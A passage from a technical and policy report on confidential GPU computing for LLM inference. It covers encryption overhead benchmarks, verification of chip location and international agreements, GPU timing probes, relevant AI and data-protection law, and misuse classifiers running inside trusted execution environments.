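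When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the NVLink connections between them also reduced the bandwidth of those connections by 10% to 18%. For MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters, the total loss was about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. Four GPUs delivered 94% of the throughput of eight, so the provider in this case would do better to use four.

These figures, which produce the paper's headline range of 1% to 3%, are for replies of 2,048 tokens. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, and a long reply spreads that slowdown over more tokens. On the eight GPUs, with prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss depended heavily on reply length.

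| Length of reply | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

The clinic's 400-token summary falls between the first two rows, so its provider should expect a loss of 10% to 14% on such a server, even if it is well configured. Each row comes from a single run, and results vary considerably between runs. Another single run with 2,048-token replies showed a 4.8% loss, but repeated runs settled at about 3%.

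Protection made training on eight GPUs take 10% to 13% longer, because the GPUs exchange results throughout. One training step on a model of 41 billion parameters took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95. With 8-bit numbers, which make the arithmetic faster, protection lengthened the step by 24%, since communication then made up more of the total time. Asad and Grunseid think software can't remove the delay from protecting communication between GPUs.

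### How the other measurements compare

NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal speed. Its own table for a 397-billion-parameter model on the B300 shows speed losses from 1.0% to 7.5%, averaging 3.9%, across 14 combinations of load and prompt length. The advertised figure is close to the best case. NVIDIA got it with modified software similar to that of Asad and Grunseid. The two sets of results support each other, although both come from sellers.

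Yin and Wang also work for a seller, Phala, but report less favorable figures. Most of their B300 tests showed losses of 13% to 27%, though a service that received requests slowly enough to leave the server partly idle lost only 1.1%. For one model, turning off a vLLM setting raised throughput under protection from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. An unprotected server with the setting on reached 4,522, so the remaining loss is about 9%. Yin and Wang put it at about 1% because they compare with an unprotected server that also has the setting off, but an operator without protection would leave it on. Most of these results are single runs, because the researchers had the hardware for only a limited time.

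They also found that the same software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300. A faster GPU finishes its arithmetic sooner, but traffic to and from the CVM takes just as long, so measurements on the older H100 are mostly of historical interest. *Confidential LLM Inference*, a 2025 study from ETH Zurich with support from Intel, measured losses of 4% to 8% on an H100 with a 7-billion-parameter model. It also tested models on main processors without a GPU, inside Intel's TEEs. This reduced throughput by less than 10% on one processor, but the loss under TDX was 12% to 24% when the model was spread over two. For small models with few simultaneous requests, a protected processor could still be cheaper per token than a confidential GPU.

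*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports tests done for Mozilla on a Google Cloud machine. Throughput fell by 15% and 17% on two models, measured against normal speed as in the other studies. The paper gives the losses as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed. These higher figures are the extra capacity a provider would need, and the paper advises reserving 15% to 25%. The wait for the first token grew by 22% and 28%.

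| Measured by | GPU | Set-up | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | One GPU, small model | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | One GPU, two models | 15–17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | One GPU, standard SGLang | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Four or eight GPUs, tuned, long replies | 1.5–3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Modified SGLang, 1,024-token replies | 1.0–7.5% |
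| Yin and Wang | B300 | Mostly default vLLM settings, busy server | 13–27% |

For the newest GPU generation, Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-unencrypted performance" across a whole rack. There seems to be no independent measurement yet.

### Losing sight of the GPU

Engineers usually use a profiler, a tool that shows how long each part of a program takes, to find out why a server is slow. Much of this information comes from performance counters inside the GPU. Confidential mode turns these counters off to prevent leaks. Even before confidential GPUs, according to NVIDIA's help page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, the company's drivers closed the counters to ordinary users on normal machines after a security notice about research into GPU side channels.

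Asad and Grunseid found that the profiler Nsight Systems still starts in confidential mode but switches off its tracing of GPU work. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* rules out profiling with its other main tool, Nsight Compute, in any confidential mode. CUDA events, the markers usually used to time GPU work, can give negative times. An NVIDIA operations guide (2025) calls this method "Inaccurate. Not recommended".

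Losing accurate event timers can make the server slower as well as harder to study. Some software times several ways of doing a calculation and picks the fastest, so false times may lead it to pick a slow one. NVIDIA's fix is to read the GPU's global timer, which still works. Because software inside the CVM can still measure time this way, removing the event timers doesn't prevent a program there from using timing as a side channel.

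NVIDIA offers a development mode, CC-DevTools, that keeps the encryption on and restores access to the performance counters (Nertney and Mandakolathur). The clinic's attestation checks should reject a GPU in this mode, so engineers have to test with made-up letters, and a fault that appears only under real traffic will be much harder to find. The cloud company that owns the machine sees even less than the engineers do.

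The loss of visibility also makes speed harder to measure. Asad and Grunseid could time individual launches only in a debug mode that slows the GPU, so they took their throughput figures from separate runs. Yin and Wang inferred the 330 microseconds per copy from timings inside the CVM, without seeing what the GPU's copy engines were doing. These limits may partly explain why the two papers disagree about launches and copies.

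### Costs outside the published figures

Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long it takes to perform attestation or start a confidential virtual machine. Both times matter when the provider has to add servers quickly. Loading the model can take longer than either. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto a confidential B300 with the standard method, and 8.4 seconds with their own loader. Protection was on in both cases, so the difference comes from the software, not from protection.

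They also didn't measure traffic between servers. Some large services read prompts on one set of machines and write replies on another, so they have to send each KV cache across the network. Ordinary GPUs do this with GPUDirect RDMA, which moves data between a GPU and the network card without passing through main memory. NVIDIA's confidential modes don't support it. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 GB/s between confidential GPU servers, compared with 40 GB/s normally. At those speeds, the clinic's cache would take about 220 milliseconds to move instead of 16.

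NVIDIA's 2025 guide lists Multi-Instance GPU partitions as unsupported, so a provider with a small model and few users would have to reserve a whole GPU. The idle time could cost more than the encryption.

These tests don't include defences against a host that watches memory accesses, so a provider that uses OTRO to hide the tokenizer's lookups also has to allow for OTRO's delay.

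## Who would do the verifying: customers, regulators and states

A provider that accepts the overhead of protection still needs somebody to check its evidence. The clinic does this in its own case, but the model's owner, a regulator or a foreign government may also want evidence about the same server. These parties have different questions and different access to the server.

| Party | What it wants to know | What access it has | Whom it distrusts |
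|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, such as the clinic | Who could read the letter, and whether the promised model answered | Its own connection, the attestation reports and whatever the provider publishes | The provider and the cloud company |
| Model owner whose weights run on others' machines | Whether anyone could copy the weights or run them without permission | Control of the decryption key | Whoever runs the machines |
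| Regulator | Whether a company obeys the law, for instance on where its chips are | Legal power to demand documents, inspect and fine, mostly within its own territory | The company |
| Foreign state under an agreement | Whether another state's chips are doing work that the agreement forbids | Only what the other state has agreed to | The other state, its companies and possibly the chip maker |

The model owner has the strongest position because it can withhold the key until a machine passes attestation. The clinic can withhold its letter, but no large provider will open its code for one clinic. A regulator can compel a company to open its code, but the regulator will inspect only a few machines, and only occasionally.

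Verification is hardest for a foreign state, because the inspected state controls the building and can readily attack the memory bus. The inspected state will also refuse any check that reveals its citizens' private messages or its companies' model weights.

These interests can conflict. The clinic wants the operator to know nothing about its prompts, while a government that restricts who may use advanced chips wants the operator to know its customers well.

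### Relying on the chip maker

All four parties depend on the chip maker because it controls the GPU's firmware, identity key and reference values. According to Gu and colleagues, only the GPU's secure processor can reach the identity key, but outsiders can't examine that processor's firmware.

The clinic can probably accept having to trust NVIDIA, which has little to gain from one patient's letter and would lose a great deal if it were caught helping a provider cheat. A US regulator looking for smuggled chips has more reason for doubt, because NVIDIA earns money from the sales under investigation. A foreign state has to consider that NVIDIA must obey US law. Even if NVIDIA's managers are honest, the US government might order them to sign special firmware and keep it secret.

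The danger is greatest where NVIDIA could lie to one customer without leaving a trace. For example, its remote service could return "pass" for a single tampered GPU, and nobody else would see the result. Lying would be harder if customers checked their GPUs locally against reference values in a public log, because NVIDIA would have to publish the false value where anyone could find it. Chips could also be designed to reject firmware that lacks a second signature from an independent body. Neither measure would reveal a flaw that NVIDIA had built into the circuits.

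### The dispute over the H20

In July 2025, the US government allowed NVIDIA to resume sales of the H20, a less powerful relative of the H100 made for the Chinese market. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, which are hidden ways to access or control it. The regulator pointed to US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and to claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was ready, but it published no technical evidence.

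NVIDIA denied the allegation. In December 2025, NVIDIA stated again that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

NVIDIA's denial was weak evidence because the company would have issued it whether or not its chips had a backdoor. China's accusation was also weak evidence because China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. The evidence that could have settled the matter depends on the kind of backdoor.

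An H20 has no internet connection of its own, so if it secretly reported its location or data, the report would have to leave through the server, which the Chinese customer controls. The customer could record all the server's traffic for several months and look for messages that no known program had sent. Finding one and tracing it to the GPU would come close to proving the regulator's case. A remote shutdown command would also have to arrive through the server, so a customer could block it by disconnecting the server from the internet.

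Traffic records can't rule out a hidden timer that stops the chip on a certain date, because a timer needs no outside contact. For inspectors to rule one out, NVIDIA would have to give them the firmware's source code and a way to confirm that the chip runs it. It would also have to explain the undocumented registers and open its closed drivers. The inspectors would then take some H20s at random from ordinary shipments, strip them layer by layer and compare the circuits with the design. The chip has about 80 billion transistors, so they could examine only the most suspicious parts.

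NVIDIA could pass all these tests and still add a shutdown function later, since it can sign new firmware at any time. The same is true of any chip maker that controls its chips' firmware. Customers can defend themselves by refusing updates, but then they also go without security fixes. Evidence could therefore help show whether the H20 has a backdoor now, though it may not settle the question, and it can't rule out a later one.

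### Checking where a chip is

The US proposals that worried the Chinese regulator have since moved close to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make chip makers track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three permitted methods: data centre inspections, statements by the companies, and pings, which are signals a chip answers so that someone can estimate its location.

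Pings work because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server's challenge after t milliseconds, the signal went there and back, so

distance ≤ 100 km × t.

Suppose a company says its GPUs are in southern Malaysia, and a server in Singapore sends the challenge. A chip in southern Malaysia could answer within a few milliseconds. A chip in China, at least 2,000 km away, would need 20 milliseconds or more. The operator can delay an answer to make a chip look farther away, but it can't speed up the signal to make a chip look closer.

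The chip itself has to sign the answer with a key that never leaves it, or an accomplice in Singapore could answer for a chip in China. The time the chip takes to sign also has to be predictable, because every millisecond of uncertainty adds 100 km to the possible distance. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, equivalent to a third of a millisecond. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which side of a nearby border it is on.

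The industry has disagreed about whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it. NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment on his account. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) also reports that CSET found pings the cheapest of the three methods, and that MIT Technology Review considers them the hardest to evade.

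NVIDIA already has a similar service, Fleet Intelligence, which collects data from an open-source program that customers install on their servers. NVIDIA announced the service in December 2025, describing it as optional and unable to change a GPU's settings. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* relays a Reuters report that the service estimates a chip's location from the delay between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers, about as accurately as looking up an internet address.

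On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require the service for neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the US. The requirement is meant to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces export controls. NVIDIA said the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that the company would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

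The requirement leaves several gaps. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated procedure or penalty for customers who refuse. NVIDIA says the service checks each GPU's signed evidence daily or on demand, but only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. An H100 or H200 can send data to the service without this proof of identity. A smuggler would not install the program, so the useful signal is a chip that stops reporting. Someone then has to find out whether the chip has crossed a border or broken down.

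The checks also rely on NVIDIA throughout, so an auditor who suspected the company would need to challenge the chips directly from the auditor's own servers.

Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia without moving them. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued rules on this kind of remote access, which NVIDIA says it will apply worldwide. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. An American reseller with a Malaysian office told Martin that honest customers who have already been vetted now face more checks. If those customers rent confidential GPUs, the cloud company can confirm who they are but can't see what they run.

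The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act by 11 November. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed agreed in early December to include it in the final version. In this version, the Commerce Department would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

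The bill would show where a chip is but wouldn't let anyone switch it off. Foster plans a stronger bill next year that would require every advanced processor to verify its licence before it connects. A chip that stops working without a licence from a foreign government is close to what the Chinese regulator alleged in 2025. Buyers abroad would know the feature existed but would still need to ask who controlled it.

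### Checking an agreement between states

Proposals for verifying an international agreement would check more than a chip's location. The most ambitious put a rule-enforcing device next to the AI chip. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called such devices flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, in a 2024 memo. In these designs, a secure processor monitors the instructions and data going to the chip and blocks work that breaks agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. A sealed casing disables the device if somebody opens it. Both states would have to inspect the device's design, and preferably its manufacturing, because otherwise they would have to trust the device instead of the GPU.

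Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined two simpler mechanisms in 2024. One is an expiring licence that the chip must renew, much like Foster's idea. The other, called a fixed set, lets a small group of chips communicate quickly with one another but limits their connection to everything else. The group can answer prompts but can't easily join thousands of other chips to train a large model.

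At a limit of 10 MB per second, the clinic's letter and its summary, about 11 kB together, would take a millisecond to send. Training a 41-billion-parameter model across several groups with 16-bit numbers would require exchanging about 82 GB after each step, which would take over two hours. The limit would also make it impractical for a service to move KV caches between groups, since the clinic's 655 MB cache would take more than a minute. It would restrict training less if the groups exchanged results less often or compressed them first.

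Inspectors could also rely on records and sampling. Under a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are training, and developers would keep records that explain those weights. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips. If a state used 500 of its 100,000 declared chips for forbidden training, a sample of 600 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.995^600) of including at least one of them. Sampling would miss chips that the state never declared, so inspectors would also need a reliable count of chips, which location checks and sales records could help provide.

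A TEE can help when an auditor and a developer both have secrets. An auditor who wants to test a model for dangerous abilities won't show the questions to the developer, who could train the model to pass, and the developer won't hand over the weights. Both can encrypt their material to a CVM after checking its attestation. The CVM runs the test, releases only the score, and signs it together with the hashes of the weights and the questions. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 contains less than 7 bits of information, so a single test reveals very little. The clinic could later compare the hash of the audited weights with the hash in its server's report.

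Researchers have built prototypes of such audits, including one in 2025 that ran standard tests on an openly published model. Between hostile states, the weak point is physical access to the machine. The state hosting it could extract its keys and sign any score it liked, so the test would have to run at a neutral site or under joint guard.

No treaty requires any of these designs, and no commercial GPU includes a flexHEG device. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that even the H100 has no tamper-proof record of how it has been used.

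### Measuring a GPU without trusting it

Monfared and colleagues asked what an outsider could learn if neither the host nor the GPU were trustworthy. In their approach, the outsider sends the GPU a task that takes a known time when the chip is free, then measures how long the answer takes. A late answer suggests that the GPU is busy with something else, or that the work is happening elsewhere.

They tested four probes on NVIDIA's T4, an older and smaller GPU, and on the H100.

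| Probe | What the GPU has to do | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Search for an input whose hash falls below a target | On a T4, answers slowed when a language model ran alongside, and more so with a larger model | Constant use of power and memory |
| Verifiable delay function | Square a large number again and again; extra processors can't shorten the chain | On a T4, more regular times than proof of work, and also slower alongside language models | Constant use of power and memory |
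| Matrix multiplication | Multiply large random matrices on the circuits that do most of a language model's arithmetic | On an H100, larger models running alongside caused longer delays | Constant use of power and memory |
| Memory residency | Hash a 60 GB block of random data held in GPU memory | On an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data was in main memory | Little power, but 60 GB of GPU memory |

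In the first three probes, the outsider needs to check the answer without repeating all the work. This is easy for a hash. For the matrices, the researchers used Freivalds' algorithm. To check whether A × B = C, the outsider picks a random list of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. With matrices of 32,768 rows and columns, computing the product directly takes about 35 trillion multiplications, while five rounds of checking take about 16 billion, some 2,200 times fewer.

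The proof-of-work probe takes a long time to detect a slowdown because finding an answer is partly luck. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the outsider would have to average 400 answers to reduce the random error to 5% and clearly detect a 10% slowdown.

The memory probe is quicker and less disruptive. The outsider fills most of the GPU's memory with random data, which can't be compressed, and then sends challenges at random moments, at most two minutes apart. Each challenge includes a new random value so that the GPU can't prepare its answer in advance. An operator who wants the memory for a large model has to move the random data to main memory, and fetching it back over the PCIe bus delays the answers. When the researchers loaded a 72-billion-parameter model alongside the random data, some of the data no longer fitted and the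 answers were visibly late.

An operator might try to use the memory for something else between challenges. If it moved the block out for 10 seconds at a time, each attempt would have about a 16% chance of being caught. After 20 attempts, the chance of having been caught at least once would be about 97%.

The probe can miss some workloads, though. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight and would fit beside the 60 GB block on an 80 GB card. The researchers compared the GPU's own memory only with main memory, but an operator could keep the block on a neighbouring GPU. The delay would then be shorter, because the link between GPUs is much faster than PCIe. A spare H100 could also answer in place of a busy one. The researchers describe a way to identify the type of GPU from its rounding errors, but it can't tell two H100s apart. An inspector could counter this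 by challenging all the declared chips at once, since the operator would then need a spare for each.

Monfared and colleagues state that they haven't measured how often the probes would raise false alarms or miss a violation, and that the probes aren't cryptographic proof. The memory probe is probably most useful for checking that a chip is idle, as an agreement to halt large training runs might require, because on a working server it would take up most of the memory that the clinic's model needs. None of the probes shows what a busy GPU is computing. This keeps the clinic's letter private from the inspector, but it also means the inspector can't tell from the delay whether the chip is summarizing letters or training a weapon-design model.

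### What the law requires

Data protection law helps the clinic more than AI law does. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a clinic must give the clinic the information needed to show that the company follows the rules, and must allow audits, including inspections. The regulation doesn't require this information to include technical proof, so a provider will usually offer a certificate.

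The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also assess risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The European Commission can ask for access to a model, including its source code. But the act doesn't require providers to offer attestation, publish the software that handles prompts, or prove to customers that the documented model generated a reply.

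The voluntary code of practice for these developers comes closer. Its security chapter includes confidential computing with attested hardware among the ways to protect unreleased weights, where appropriate. This protects the model owner, but the code has no equivalent measure for customers' prompts.

Some of the act's rules could weaken confidentiality. High-risk AI systems, which include some medical ones, will have to record events automatically, and organizations that use them will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But a system could comply by recording times and errors but not the text, or by encrypting the log with the clinic's key.

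In the US, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and to publish how they manage severe risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires evidence of where a prompt went or who could read it. The Chip Security Act would add a duty that covers the location of chips but not the data on them.

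A provider can therefore meet all these AI rules on an ordinary server whose staff can read every letter.

### Hiding prompts while looking for misuse

An operator that can't read prompts can't search them for signs that someone is planning an attack or writing malicious software. One way to address this is to run a classifier inside the TEE, as Google and Meta already do for some checks.

This works for requests that are dangerous in themselves, but mistakes are a problem. Suppose a service handles a million prompts a day, 10 of them dangerous. A classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous prompts and wrongly flags one harmless prompt in a thousand would flag 9 dangerous prompts and about 1,000 harmless ones. If staff read every flagged prompt, 99% of what they read would be private and harmless. If nobody reads them, about 1,000 honest users are refused with no one to appeal to, and the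 company learns nothing about the 9 dangerous prompts.

The protected software could instead count flags and release an account's name only after, say, five in a week. If errors are independent, an honest customer who sends 100 prompts a week would reach five by chance about once in 13 million weeks. But a clinic that treats poisonings would trigger the same mistake repeatedly, so the company would need a way to exempt it.

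Counting each account's activity doesn't stop someone who spreads the work over 50 accounts. And if the service has deleted old prompts, no one can search them for a newly discovered type of attack. A service could keep encrypted prompts for 30 days under a key divided between the company and an outside body, so that neither could decrypt them alone. But then the claim that only the named software could read a prompt would hold only as long as the two didn't cooperate, and a court could order them to.

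The clinic also has to trust the classifier. If the provider publishes it, attackers can test prompts on it in private until one gets through. But a secret classifier could flag every letter that mentions a certain illness, and even a yes-or-no flag would then reveal a diagnosis. The provider can keep the classifier's weights secret as long as it publishes the code that limits what the classifier can send out, and under what conditions.

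Whether this is enough depends mainly on how much misuse investigators find only by looking back through old prompts. The companies hold those figures, and outsiders can't judge until they are published. For the clinic, a service that refuses some prompts but keeps none is clearly better. For a model that could help someone attack a power grid, a regulator could reasonably require some form of retention.

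### What each party would have to publish or permit

- The chip maker would publish its firmware and closed drivers, the meaning of every register that the host can read, and a public log of reference values. It would permit checks that don't use its own service, and inspections of chips that somebody else has picked at random.
- The AI provider would publish the software that handles prompts in a form that outsiders can rebuild, the hash of the model it runs, and the rules for anything that leaves the TEE. It would permit outside researchers to test live machines.
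- The cloud company would publish the identities of the processors and GPUs in its data centres. It would permit inspections of the buildings by people it didn't choose.
- The model owner would publish a hash of its weights and permit auditors to run secret tests on them inside a TEE.
- The customer would publish nothing, but would permit an automatic check for misuse inside the TEE. Its software would have to refuse to send data to a server that fails attestation.
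- The regulator would publish which technical evidence it accepts and what it does with location data. It would permit companies to submit signed results from a TEE in place of customers' prompts.
- States that sign an agreement would declare their advanced chips and where they are. They would permit visits at short notice, random sampling, and checking equipment that both sides have examined.
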